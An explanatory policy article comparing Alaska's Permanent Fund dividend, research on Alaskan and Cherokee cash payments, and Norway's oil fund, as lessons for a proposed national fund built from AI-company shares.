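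The 2022 payment was unusually large because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up oil prices. It arrived weeks before an election in which Walker was trying to win back the governorship from Dunleavy. For many voters the choice came down to which governor had sent the bigger cheques, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *Walker hopes voters willing to accept hard truths*. Walker lost the election. High oil prices probably did more to raise the 2022 payment than Dunleavy did, but that is hard to explain to voters who are comparing the amounts they received.

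### How $3,800 became $1,200

Dunleavy's last budget, for the fiscal year that began in July 2026, again asked for a full dividend. The record in the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *2026 Legislature* (2026) shows how quickly the amount shrank:

| Stage | Total cost | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's proposal | $2,366 million | about $3,800 |
| House | $992 million | about $1,500 |
| Senate and final budget | $674 million | $1,000 |

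Dunleavy's proposal would have left a $1.5 billion deficit, according to *Governor's race survey* (Herz, 2026). Covering it would have taken almost half of the state's main savings account, which is separate from the Permanent Fund. He also proposed a statewide sales tax, so Alaskans would have paid a new tax partly to receive bigger cheques. The legislature rejected that plan.

Then the war in Iran began, and oil prices rose sharply. In March the state raised its revenue forecast by more than half a billion dollars. On 1 April the House Finance Committee put the $3,800 payment into its budget. Neal Foster of Nome, a Democrat, cast the decisive vote. The plan relied on taking nearly $1.5 billion from savings, which requires approval from three-quarters of each chamber. If that vote failed, the payment would fall to about $1,500.

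On the House floor, three Republicans joined the Democratic-led majority to remove the planned savings withdrawal and the larger payment with it, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). One of them, Jeremy Bynum, said he had spent his career making sure "that the numbers match". Even the $1,500 payment would have used about 15 percent of the state's general-purpose money.

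Senate leaders wanted a $1,000 dividend, the figure they had suggested in January when oil was cheap. In KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), Bert Stedman, a Republican who helped lead the Senate's budget work, said any extra money should go to school buildings that were "literally falling apart". Another Senate leader, Cathy Giessel, said $1,000 was not enough but that the state could not afford more without new revenue.

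In May, the two chambers agreed on a $1,000 dividend plus $200 of energy relief from the oil windfall. North Slope oil was above $120 a barrel that week, and Will Stapp, a Republican, complained that the state was "absolutely swimming in money", according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. He had a point about that year's revenue, but the next budget would balance only if oil averaged at least $74 a barrel, and it had averaged $67 before the war. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirmed the $1,200 total in September, and the first payments went out on 1 October.

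The Senate president, Gary Stevens, argued that residents receive a second dividend that they don't notice, because the fund pays for services that would otherwise require an income or sales tax. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, considers the same arrangement a tax. He campaigns for larger payments and says that withholding them spares high earners, non-resident workers and oil companies from paying for government.

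Both descriptions are accurate, but Keithley's makes it clearer who pays. Cutting a $3,800 payment to $1,000 costs every resident $2,800, which is 14 percent of income for someone who earns $20,000 a year and 1.4 percent for someone who earns $200,000. Few legislatures would pass an income tax with those rates. A legislature can cut the dividend because the cut does not look like a tax and many residents would rather lose part of a payment than start filing state tax returns.

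### The payment in the governor's race

Seventeen people ran in the August 2026 primary for governor, and the dividend divided Republicans from one another as much as from Democrats. Bernadette Wilson, whom President Trump endorsed, promised in her official voter statement to restore the full formula, and she wanted drastic cuts to state government. Dave Bronson, a Republican former mayor of Anchorage, said that cuts could not pay for it even if the state fired every employee (Rosen, 2026, *Alaska gubernatorial candidates participate in first forum since a post-primary ballot shuffle*). Earlier in the year, Bronson had told Herz that he would propose the full amount, at a cost of $2.4 billion, and then negotiate.

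Walker also ran again, proposing to end the payment, but did not reach the final four. *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* (Stone, 2026) reports that he and his running mate would have given each resident a final $10,000. For 620,000 people, that would cost $6.2 billion. Because $10,000 equals ten years of $1,000 payments, a retired person might gain. A child would probably lose, and Alaskans not yet born would get nothing from a fund that the state set up partly for them.

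Kreiss-Tomkins told Herz he would have proposed $1,500. He later told Alaska Public Media that $1,000 to $2,000 was a good starting point, and that anyone who wanted more had to find the revenue. He wants some of that revenue to come from Hilcorp, a large oil producer that pays no state corporate income tax because its profits pass directly to its owner. He would also replace the old formula with a share of the annual draw, so that the payment and the budget would at least depend on the same number.

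He won in November with 50.8 percent of the vote, ahead of three Republicans: Wilson (28.1), Bronson (13.6) and Treg Taylor (7.7) (Bickerton, 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). Democrats did well nationally that year, and Alaskans were also worried about schools and the cost of living, so the result doesn't tell us what voters thought of the dividend. But it does show that a candidate can win in Alaska without promising a full dividend. No leading candidate in the general election proposed abolishing it.

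### Who runs the fund

Six trustees oversee APFC. The governor appoints them without needing the legislature's approval and can remove a trustee by giving a reason in writing. Four are members of the public with financial experience, and two are heads of state departments who work for the governor. The trustees choose the investment policy and hire the chief executive, but they have no say over the size of the payment.

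This gives a governor considerable influence. When the trustees dismissed the chief executive, Angela Rodell, in December 2021, many legislators suspected that Dunleavy had used that influence. The fund had reported a return of nearly 30 percent a few months earlier. Rodell had publicly opposed taking more than the annual draw, while Dunleavy had proposed an extra withdrawal to help pay for larger dividends. Rodell called her dismissal political retribution, which the trustees denied. Investigators working for the legislature found no evidence that Dunleavy had ordered it. Even without an order from him, the dismissal could discourage the next chief executive from criticising a withdrawal.

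Politicians have also pressed the trustees to invest more of the money inside Alaska. The trustees set aside $200 million, a tiny part of the fund, for outside managers to invest there. One of the investments was in Peter Pan Seafood, a fish processor that went into receivership in 2024. Any private investment programme has some failures, so a stronger objection to investing locally is that the fund exists to give Alaska an income that does not depend on Alaska's economy. If it owned many local businesses, it would lose money in the same years that the state's revenue fell.

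### A large fund with little money to spend

The fund was worth $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026 and had returned 12.42 percent over the fiscal year, according to APFC. By 31 July it was worth $87.9 billion, almost entirely because the $4.0 billion draw had left its accounts. The state can spend only a small part of the fund.

The fund has two accounts, the principal and the *earnings reserve*. The constitution bars the state from spending the principal or its paper gains, which together came to $73.8 billion in June. The earnings reserve receives the fund's net income, and all state withdrawals come from it. After APFC set aside the $4.0 billion draw, the reserve had $10.6 billion of realised earnings and another $3.5 billion of paper gains. With no new income, the $10.6 billion would cover two more annual draws and part of a third.

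If a long slump emptied the reserve, Alaska could own a fund worth more than $60 billion and be unable to withdraw any of it. The state would lose both its biggest source of general revenue and the money for the payment to residents. The fund's managers could postpone this by selling assets that had risen in value, since the profits would count as earnings. But they would then be choosing investments to suit an accounting rule, and in a bad enough market few assets could be sold at a profit.

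A few years ago, withdrawals had exceeded earnings in four of the previous five years, and independent observers thought the reserve could run out within four years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money losing year*. Since then the fund has had two strong years. Realised earnings in the reserve rose from $6.4 billion in June 2025 to $10.6 billion a year later, not counting the money set aside for the next draw.

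Part of that improvement came from skipping a transfer to the principal. The state is supposed to move some earnings into the principal each year to protect it from inflation, but the legislature did not appropriate that money in the 2026 fiscal year, so about $1.5 billion stayed in the reserve. The legislature has approved a transfer of roughly the same size for the current year.

The trustees and Kreiss-Tomkins want to amend the constitution to merge the two accounts. The state could then take its annual draw from the whole fund, and the constitution would limit the size of the draw instead of protecting a particular account. University endowments commonly work this way. The amendment would need two-thirds of each chamber of the legislature and a majority of voters.

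Keithley opposes a merger on its own. He says it would let the state keep drawing in years when the fund had earned too little, by spending principal that is now protected. He thinks this would protect government spending more than it would protect the fund. He would accept a merger if the same amendment also capped state spending and guaranteed residents a fixed share of the draw, preferably half. Half of the 2026 draw would have been around $3,000 per resident. He calculates that even with a half share, residents would receive an average of $975 million a year less than under the old formula between the 2028 and 2036 fiscal years.

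He is right that a merger would remove an absolute limit. But the present system barely protects the earnings reserve, since a simple majority of legislators can pass a law overriding the 5 percent limit and spend everything in the account. A constitutional limit on the draw would stop that. The size of the draw matters more than either side tends to admit. The fund returned 6.27 percent a year over the five years to July 2026. After a 5 percent draw, that leaves too little to keep up with inflation, whichever account the money comes from.

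Any amendment may need to guarantee residents a share to pass, because legislators who want full dividends have little reason to give up their bargaining power for a rule that protects only the budget. In 2021, Kreiss-Tomkins led a bipartisan group that recommended settling the fund's structure, the payment and a spending limit together. He says he would consider putting the payment in the constitution as part of a wider deal. He takes office on 7 December 2026, and his first budget is due eight days later, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Governor-elect JKT Shares Views In Hometown Paper Interview* (2026).

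## What studies of Alaskan and Cherokee payments found

Alaska's payment is the world's closest equivalent to a long-running basic income, meaning regular, unconditional cash for everyone. Economists have found that it reduces poverty and has little visible effect on employment. The most striking results about children come from a different programme, run by a Cherokee tribe in North Carolina, which made larger payments than Alaska's to families who were poorer.

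### Whether people work less

Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the payment, so researchers can't compare Alaskans who receive it with similar Alaskans who don't. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) instead compares Alaska with a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. Jones and Marinescu chose the weights so that the average resembled Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in employment, industries, ages and education. In those years, 63.9 percent of people aged 16 or over had jobs, both in Alaska and in the six-state average. If the payments, which began in 1982, discouraged people from working, Alaska's employment rate should then have fallen below that average.

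From 1982 to 2014, Alaska's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than that of the mixture of other states used for comparison. To test whether a gap of that size could have arisen by chance, the two economists repeated the calculation 1,836 times for other states and other starting years, when no payments had begun. About 94 percent of those runs produced a larger gap than Alaska's.

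Jones and Marinescu did find more part-time work. Before the payments, about 10 percent of Alaskans aged 16 or over worked part-time, and the share rose by 1.8 percentage points relative to the comparison states. Only 2 percent of the other runs produced a change that large. Most of the increase seems to have come from married women. Some may have cut their hours and others may have taken a part-time job after not working, but the data don't show how many did each. The result also depends on which states Alaska is compared with. When they used one mixture of states for both outcomes, the part-time increase shrank to 1.1 points and could have been due to chance. When they compared Alaska with Washington State alone, it almost disappeared.

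The employment result is surprising because people who receive money usually work a little less. A study of Swedish lottery winners found that a $140,000 prize reduced employment by about 2 percentage points. An average Alaskan household's lifetime payments are worth about $119,000 today, so at the same rate they should reduce employment by 1.7 points.

But unlike a lottery prize, Alaska's payment also goes to the recipient's neighbours. If one woman in Fairbanks gets $4,000 and works less, local restaurants are hardly affected, but if every household gets $4,000, the restaurants have more customers and need more staff. Jones and Marinescu assume that Alaskans spend half of the payment soon after it arrives and that about 69 percent of that spending stays in the state. On those assumptions, the extra spending should raise employment by 1.0 point, leaving a predicted net fall of 0.7 points,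 fairly close to the 0.1-point rise they measured.

This could also explain why an earlier study by the economists Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found that the payment reduced working hours. They relied partly on comparing families of different sizes, since a family of five gets more money than a couple. But large and small families live in the same local economy, so the comparison misses any hiring the payment causes.

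The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The statistical range around the main employment estimate runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, which includes the 1.7-point fall that the lottery study predicts with no extra hiring. Jones and Marinescu also found that employment fell in industries that sell mostly outside the state and held steady in those that serve local customers, as expected if local spending creates jobs. However, the comparison states matched Alaska very poorly on these measures. The study makes a collapse in employment very unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest decline.

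### Poverty and inequality

In 2015 the payment lifted about 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty, reducing the number of poor people in the state by about a third, according to estimates by Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage. *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska* (Saport, 2017) summarises their work. The payment that year was unusually large, at $2,072 a person, or $8,288 for a family of four.

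The effect is strongest where incomes are lowest. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, estimates that the payment cut poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28 percent to less than 22 percent. Across the state, about 10 percent of children lived in poor families, a figure that would have been as high as 15 percent without the payment. These estimates compare people's incomes with and without the payment, so they are too high if people would have earned more without it. The employment results suggest that this is not a big problem.

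Alaska's payment reduced the number of rural Alaska Natives in poverty by 46 percent in 2000, but by only 22 percent between 2011 and 2015, according to *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska's Indigenous peoples* (Berman, 2018). The effect shrank mainly because the payment has not kept up with prices. Some families also receive more in dividends from the regional corporations that Alaska Natives own, so fewer need the state's money to stay above the poverty line.

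Berman has called cutting the payment "the most regressive tax ever proposed" (quoted in Keithley 2026, *The Friday column*). His poverty estimates support the general point that cuts are regressive, since the people the payment lifts out of poverty are the first to fall back into it when the state reduces the payment.

Some research finds that Alaska's payment increases income inequality in both the short and the long run, according to Alaska Business's summary of a University of Alaska review. The magazine calls this perhaps the most unexpected result in the field. An equal payment should reduce inequality, because it raises a low income by a larger percentage than a high one.

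For inequality to rise, something else has to outweigh this. Richer families might invest their payments while poorer ones spend theirs, or the extra spending might mostly benefit business owners. The stock market could also explain the result. Under the old formula, the payment was high after good years for the market, which are also good years for people who own a lot of shares. In a comparison of years with large and small payments, the market's effect could look like the payment's effect, so the inequality findings are much harder to trust than the poverty findings.

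### Whether people spend it when it arrives

Alaskans know months ahead that the money is coming. In standard economic theory, a family that expects $4,000 in October should spread the extra spending over the year, so its spending shouldn't jump when the payment arrives. In 2003 the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh tested this with a national survey of household spending and found that Alaskan families behaved much as the theory predicts.

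In *Revisiting the Response of Household Spending to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, Kueng (2015) traced most of that result to bad income data. Hsieh had measured each family's payment against its reported income, and too many families reported implausibly low incomes. If a family that earns $60,000 reports $2,000, a $4,000 payment looks like twice its annual income. The family won't triple its spending, so it seems not to react to the payment. When Kueng instead measured the payment against families' total spending, a payment equal to 10 percent of that spending raised their purchases of everyday goods by 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

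*Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (Kueng, 2018) used records of people's actual transactions, which are better evidence than a survey. It found that people spent an average of 25 percent of the Alaskan payment on services and everyday goods within three months, or $250 of a $1,000 payment. High-income households with plenty of money in the bank spent more than half.

Most people would guess the opposite, because a family with no savings has a good reason to wait for the cheque before buying winter tires, while a rich family could have bought them in July. Perhaps rich families don't bother to plan around a sum that is small for them. Poorer families may also use more of the money to pay debts or overdue bills, which would not count as new spending.

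*Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (Bohrer, 2025) describes one such bill. Allyssa Canoy, a single mother in Fairbanks, was expecting $3,000 in payments for herself and her two sons when a $2,600 delivery of heating fuel arrived early. She used the payments to cover the fuel and planned to let the boys spend the remaining $400.

Kueng's figure of 25 percent excludes durable goods such as cars and furniture. Jones and Marinescu doubled it to allow for them, and so assumed that people spend half the payment. If people actually spend less than half, the payment creates fewer jobs than Jones and Marinescu calculated.

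### Health, injuries and police reports

Steedle, Pickett and colleagues (2026) found no increase in serious injuries or deaths after Alaska's payments, in *Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality*. Critics of cash payments often worry that people will spend the money on drink and drugs, and Alaska is a good place to test this because the state pays nearly everyone on the same day. The researchers examined 36,556 serious injuries and 43,170 deaths between 2009 and 2019. They used the 30 days before each payment to predict how many would normally follow, and compared the prediction with what happened.

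They found no increase on payment day, in the following week or in the following month. The entire state had 0.11 more deaths on payment day than predicted, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Deaths from accidents, suicide and homicide did not rise either. As a check, they applied the same method to New Year's Day and the Fourth of July, when injuries usually rise, and detected both increases.

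Steedle and colleagues note, however, that a 2020 study by Watson, Guettabi and Reimer found more police reports involving drugs and alcohol in the days and weeks after the payment, though police might also look harder for such offences then. The two studies are compatible, because most people who get drunk and meet a police officer do not end up in hospital. The injury data leave out minor injuries, and the records of drug and alcohol use were too incomplete for the researchers to analyse.

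The payment seems to benefit young children modestly. Research summarised by Alaska Business links it to slightly higher birth weights, especially for low-income mothers, and to less obesity among three-year-olds.

### What Alaskans think of the payment

In a 2017 survey of Alaskans by the pollster Paul Harstad, 40 percent said the payment had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years, and 20 percent said it had made none. Fifty-five percent saw no effect on work, 21 percent thought the effect was positive and 16 percent thought it was negative. Jones and Marinescu cite these answers as support for their employment results, but people can misjudge why they or their neighbours work.

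The answers show that many Alaskans value the money, but they don't show what people would give up to keep it. A voter can like the payment and still prefer better schools or no income tax. The lopsided 1999 advisory vote against using the fund's earnings for government came closer to testing that choice. Kreiss-Tomkins's victory in 2026 without promising a full dividend may mean opinion has shifted since then, but asking people directly would give better evidence than an election does.

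### The Cherokee casino payments

In 1993, researchers in western North Carolina began studying the mental health of 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13, including about 350 from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. Three years later, the tribe opened a casino and began sharing half of the profits equally among its members. The researchers therefore happened to have detailed records of the Cherokee families from before and after the payments began.

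The tribe pays its adult members twice a year, whether or not they work or live on the reservation. It holds children's shares in trust until they turn 18, or 21 if they haven't finished high school. The payments vary with the casino's profits, so, like the proposed AI fund, they depend on a single industry. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?*, estimate that the payments raised household income by about $3,500 a year during the study. That was 15 percent of the Cherokee families' previous average income of $22,781 and would be roughly $7,000 at 2026 prices.

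In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2008) compared Cherokee children of different ages to estimate the effect of the payments. The youngest lived at home for six years while their parents received payments, and the oldest for only two. If the youngest later did better, the money might be the reason, but schools or jobs in the area might also have improved. The researchers therefore took the difference in outcomes between the youngest and oldest Cherokee children and subtracted the corresponding difference among children in nearby families that received no payments.

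For children from families that had been poor, four more years of payments led to 1.1 more years of education by age 21. These children also attended almost four more days of school every three months. Children whose families had not been poor showed no clear gain in schooling. Across all the families in the study, the payments reduced the share of children who had committed a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 percent. Parents did not work less.

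Part of the schooling result could instead come from a rule that let Cherokee teenagers collect their own payments at 18 if they had finished high school, rather than waiting until 21. This gave them a strong reason to graduate. All three age groups faced the rule, but the youngest had known about it for longer.

Later research suggests that the money also made family life less tense. In a 2018 paper, Akee and colleagues found that children became more conscientious and had fewer emotional and behavioural problems after the payments began. Those with the worst problems at the start improved the most. Parents also got on better with each other and with their children.

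*Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,266 of the participants to age 25 or 30. After adjusting for differences in childhood, it found that the Cherokee participants had about a third as many symptoms of anxiety as the others and half as many symptoms of depression. They also had better physical health and finances, but there was no clear difference in alcohol problems or social relationships.

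These effects are enormous, and the payments probably didn't cause all of them. The comparison is between Cherokee participants, who all received money, and non-Cherokee participants, who didn't, so anything else that changed for the tribe could be responsible. The tribe spent the other half of the casino profits on things such as health care, education and housing. The Cherokee participants also received their own payments as adults, which could partly explain their better finances at 30. Copeland and colleagues found larger benefits when families had received more money during childhood, which supports their interpretation. But they counted the non-Cherokee participants as having received zero, so this test partly relies on the same comparison.

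### A randomised trial with weaker results

A recent American trial avoids the problem by randomly assigning 1,000 poor mothers of newborns to receive either $333 or $20 a month. Over four years, the first group received about $15,000 more, which increased their income by 18 percent, slightly more than the casino payments added to Cherokee incomes.

*Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health*, published in 2025, found no improvement in the mothers' mental health, the children's health as reported by their mothers, or the body mass index of either. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers*, also published in 2025, covers the first three years. Families who received the larger payments were less likely to be poor, and the mothers reported more enriching activities with their children. But the mothers did not report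 significantly less hardship, and there were small signs of more distress.

The trial is better evidence about cause and effect than the Cherokee studies, and it should lower expectations for any cash payment of this size. It does not directly contradict the Cherokee results on schooling and crime, because the children in the trial are still too young to drop out of school or get arrested. The Cherokee children were also much older when their payments started.

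### What would carry over to a $1,000 national payment

Sanders's $1,000 payment is smaller than the payments in these studies. Alaska's averaged $1,495 at 2010 prices, or about $2,200 at 2026 prices. A family of four would get about $4,000 a year under Sanders's bill, compared with the roughly $7,000 that the casino added to a Cherokee household's income. If the AI fund relied on company dividends and paid closer to $120 a person, we could learn little about its effects from these studies.

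The employment findings apply fairly well to Sanders's bill. Alaska's payments equalled about 7 percent of its residents' earnings from work, while Sanders's $350 billion would be less than 3 percent of American wages. If Alaska's payments did not cause many people to stop working, Sanders's proportionally smaller ones are unlikely to do so.

Poverty would also fall, largely because the payments add directly to family income. With $1,000 each, a family of two adults and two children that is $3,000 below the poverty line would rise above it. This requires children to receive full shares, as they do in Alaska, and the bill leaves that for Congress to decide. If only adults were paid, the family would get $2,000 and stay poor.

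The findings on local jobs are harder to apply to the whole country. Alaska's fund invests around the world, so its payments bring money into the state. A national fund would mostly move money between Americans. If it paid people out of company dividends, existing shareholders would have less to spend, and if it sold shares, the money would come from the buyers. Total spending could still rise if ordinary families spend more of each dollar than shareholders do, but Kueng's results from Alaska suggest that this may not be true of a predictable annual payment.

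A national payment could also affect prices differently. Alaska has about 740,000 people and buys much of what it consumes from elsewhere, so its payment has little effect on the price of a car or a television. Payments to 340 million people could push prices up, especially for things in short supply, such as housing. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the whole country, so it would hardly react to extra spending in Alaska each October. But it might raise rates if national spending jumped, which would cancel some of the new jobs.

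In 2011 Iran began sending households cash worth 29 percent of the median family income to make up for cuts to energy subsidies, but inflation soon wiped out much of its value (Berman 2018). Sanders's payment would be far smaller, at about 1 percent of American GDP, so inflation on that scale is not a serious worry.

None of these studies measures any economic harm from raising the money through a levy on shares. Jones and Marinescu say their results apply most closely to a small payment funded by natural resources. Alaska could pay its residents without discouraging anyone from building a company, whereas the Sanders levy might reduce investment in AI. Alaska still gave up other uses of the money. Jones and Marinescu found signs that the state spent less on education than it otherwise would have, though they consider that evidence weak.

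The studies provide the least evidence about the problem that makes an AI fund appealing, that AI could take people's jobs. Most of the Alaskans in the research received the payment on top of a wage. Andrew Yang proposed $1,000 a *month* in his 2020 presidential campaign, and Jones and Marinescu say the effect of a payment that large is uncertain. At $1,000 a year, someone who lost a $60,000 job to automation would get back a little over four days' pay.

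## Norway: a large fund that sends no one a cheque

Sanders credits Norway's fund with keeping the country's oil wealth from going only to a few oil executives. Norway did achieve that, but mostly because the state taxes oil profits heavily and owns most of the biggest oil company and shares of the oil fields. The fund then saves and invests the money, and no Norwegian receives a payment from it.

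### How the state gets the oil money

Norway claimed the oil and gas under its part of the North Sea in 1963, six years before companies found the first big field. Anyone who wants to extract oil or gas there needs a licence from the state.

Oil companies pay the ordinary corporate tax of 22 percent, plus a special tax of 71.8 percent on what is left. On 100 kroner of profit, the corporate tax takes 22 kroner and the special tax takes 56 of the remaining 78, for a combined rate of 78 percent.

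Companies keep drilling despite that tax rate because the state also bears most of their costs. They can deduct an investment from the special tax in the year they make it, and if that leaves them with a loss, the state pays them the tax value of the loss in cash. Suppose a company spends $200 million on a project that turns out to be worth $300 million. The state covers roughly 78 percent of the cost and takes 78 percent of the proceeds. The company puts in about $44 million and gets back $66 million, so it earns the same 50 percent return it would have earned without the tax.

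A high tax does less damage to investment when the government shares the cost, but under the matching rule in the Sanders bill, the fund would take its free shares without paying any of it. If the AI company with 200 shares sold new ones to raise $200 million for a data centre worth $300 million, its original owners would therefore end up $50 million poorer.

The state also owns direct shares in many oil and gas fields, and a state company called Petoro manages those shares. The state owns 56 percent of Troll, the largest gas field. If the owners of Troll spend 1 billion kroner on new wells, the state pays 560 million of it and later receives 56 percent of the gas.

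The third source is Equinor, which the state founded in 1972 as Statoil and in which it still holds a 67 percent stake. Equinor pays dividends to the state as it does to any other shareholder. The state and the other shareholders elect the board, but the state lets the board and managers run the company.

Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* shows how much each part was expected to bring in that year:

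| 2026 budget forecast | Billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Taxes on oil and gas companies | 302.5 |
| Other petroleum income, mainly direct shares and Equinor | 254.9 |
| The state's own petroleum spending | −36.1 |
| **Paid into the fund** | **521.3** |
| Transferred from the fund to the budget | −452.2 |
| **Left in the fund** | **69.1** |

State ownership brings in nearly as much as the tax does, and it is the part of Norway's system that most resembles owning AI companies. From the early 1970s until 1993, the state took at least half of every new drilling licence, the same percentage as in Sanders' bill. Private companies often had to pay the state's share of exploration costs, although the state paid its own share once a field went into development.

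Norway's 50 percent state stake in oil fields is a better precedent for Sanders' bill than its fund is, but the terms were different. The oil already belonged to the state, and companies knew about the state's share before they bid for a licence, so none had to hand over half of a business it had already built. The stake was also in the field rather than the company, so Shell or Exxon could accept the state as a partner in the North Sea without giving it any shares in the company itself.

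### Why the fund owns no Norwegian oil

Parliament passed a law creating the fund in 1990, but the government was running deficits and had nothing to put in it. The finance ministry made the first deposit, of about 2 billion kroner, in 1996. The fund's official name has been the Government Pension Fund Global since 2006, though most Norwegians still call it the Oil Fund.

The government holds the oil fields and its shares in Equinor separately from the fund, and sends the fund the cash they produce. The fund buys shares and bonds in other countries. In 2019 the government decided that the fund should sell its shares in foreign companies that only explore for and produce oil, because enough of Norway's wealth already depended on the oil price.

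If the US government copied this arrangement, it would treat its AI shares as Norway treats its oil. A government department would hold the shares, and the cash they produced would go into a fund that invested in other industries. If AI then had a bad decade, the money from the good years would already be in supermarkets, banks and government bonds. The Sanders bill would keep the AI shares in the fund and protect them from having to be sold, so the fund's value would still depend on AI.

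Norway has been investing its oil revenue for so long that the investments now earn far more than the oil does. In 2025 the fund made 2,362 billion kroner on its investments, according to a 2026 Norwegian government white paper. Deposits, net of the transfer to the budget, came to 327 billion.

### The 3 percent rule

The state pays all its net oil income into the fund and then transfers back enough to cover the gap between its other income and its spending. Under a fiscal rule, that gap should not exceed the fund's expected return after inflation over time, so that the fund keeps its buying power.

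When parliament adopted the rule in 2001, the government expected a real return of 4 percent. In 2017 the government lowered the estimate to 3 percent, starting with the 2018 budget. The finance minister who lowered it came from the Progress Party, which had argued for years that Norway should use more of its oil money.

The rule is a political agreement, not a constitutional limit. A majority in parliament could vote to spend more, just as Alaska's legislature could override its 5 percent draw. Norway's politicians have mostly kept to the rule anyway. They spent more than 3 percent during the pandemic, but the rule allowed that.

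In ordinary years the government aims to spend less than 3 percent of the fund, because spending rises in recessions. The finance ministry has calculated that spending about 2.7 percent in normal times leads to a long-run average of 3 percent. If the fund falls sharply in value, the government is supposed to adjust its spending over several years. Between February and April 2025, the fund dropped from above 20,000 billion kroner to just under 18,000 billion, which reduced the value of a 3 percent share by about 60 billion kroner. Hospitals and schools did not have to cut their budgets, and the fund recovered by the summer.

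The rule also excludes some swings in the government's other income. In its 2026 budget, the government planned to spend 579.4 billion kroner of fund money by the rule's measure, but expected to withdraw only 452.2 billion in cash. Most of the difference came from a change in tax collection that brought in a large one-time sum. If the government had treated this windfall as permanent, it could have promised services it couldn't pay for the following year.

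At Norway's normal rate of 2.7 percent, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would provide $189 billion a year, or $556 a person instead of $1,029. Even that may be too high, because the Norwegian estimate is for a mix of shares and bonds from around the world, and nobody can say with much confidence what AI shares alone will return.

Norway's fund could also make its planned cash transfer in 2026 without selling anything. The government expected the fund to collect 461 billion kroner that year in interest, company dividends and similar income, which is about 2.2 percent of its value and slightly more than the transfer. The AI fund would collect about 0.6 percent of its value and be expected to pay out 5 percent.

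### How much the fund provides

The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). At about 9.6 kroner to the dollar, that is $2.3 trillion. Norway has about 5.6 million people, so the fund holds roughly $410,000 per person. Sanders's fund would be three times as large but hold about $20,600 per American.

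For 2027 the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner of fund money, as reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). On 25 November four parties agreed on a budget that would add 7.4 billion, bringing the total to 615.8 billion:

- 615.8 billion kroner divided by 5.6 million people is about 110,000 kroner each.
- That is about $11,500 a person, or $46,000 for a family of four.

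This is more than eleven times the payment that Sanders promises and nearly ten times Alaska's in 2026. If Norway sent it out as cash, the government would have to replace more than a quarter of its budget, because fund money was due to cover 26.8 percent of spending in 2026, up from 21.5 percent two years earlier. The cash transfer from the fund alone was expected to cover about 21 percent. Alaska, which abolished its income tax, gets about two-thirds of its general fund from its Permanent Fund. Norway kept its taxes, and they still pay for most public services.

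The November deal shows what Norwegians get instead of a cheque. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026), the parties agreed to spend 1.9 billion kroner on dental care, including 75 percent of the cost of necessary treatment for everyone over 75. They also set aside money to cut the price of monthly public transport passes to 499 kroner, about $52, in every county. Hospitals got another 1 billion kroner, and parents got cheaper childcare. The budget mixes fund money with taxes, so no one can say which of these the fund paid for.

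### Why Norway does not pay its citizens

The fund's legal purpose is to help finance pensions and to spread the oil wealth between present and future generations, but it has no separate pension accounts. Parliament can spend the transfer on anything in the budget, and nothing about the fund prevents Parliament from sending people cash.

One common objection is that payments would overheat the economy. If the government gives everyone more to spend when almost everyone already has a job, prices and wages go up. Exporters struggle because their costs rise and the krone may strengthen. This is a serious concern in a small country with unemployment of about 2 percent, but it also applies to hiring more nurses, so it is more a reason to limit total spending than to choose services over cash.

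The better argument for services is that Norwegians have chosen to buy many things together. The dental programme costs about 340 kroner ($35) per Norwegian. A $35 payment would make little difference to most people, but pooling the money, as insurance does, lets the programme save $3,000 for an 80-year-old who needs $4,000 of dental work.

The case for payments is strongest for people whom the services miss. A childless 40-year-old who needs no dental work and lives far from a bus route gets very little from the November deal. Cash would let him decide what he needs. Equal payments would also help people on low incomes most, while a cut in fuel tax helps people who drive a lot. Voters can also see a payment, whereas a government can waste a billion kroner of fund money on a badly planned road without anyone feeling that it came out of their own share.

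Norway could afford a modest payment. Sending $1,000 to everyone would cost about 54 billion kroner, which would raise spending in 2027 from 2.7 percent of the fund to about 3 percent. The budget would then technically obey the rule but leave nothing in reserve for a recession. Once people expected the money each year, a government would find it hard to stop the payments.

Jay Hammond thought Alaskans would protect their fund only if they got a cheque from it. Norway's experience counts against this. Its politicians have protected a much larger fund for three decades without paying citizens a dividend, while Alaska's payments have led candidates to promise larger withdrawals. But Norway started with high taxes, strong public services and several parties that had to bargain over every budget, and any of these might have protected the fund, so it would be risky to assume Congress would show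 the same restraint.

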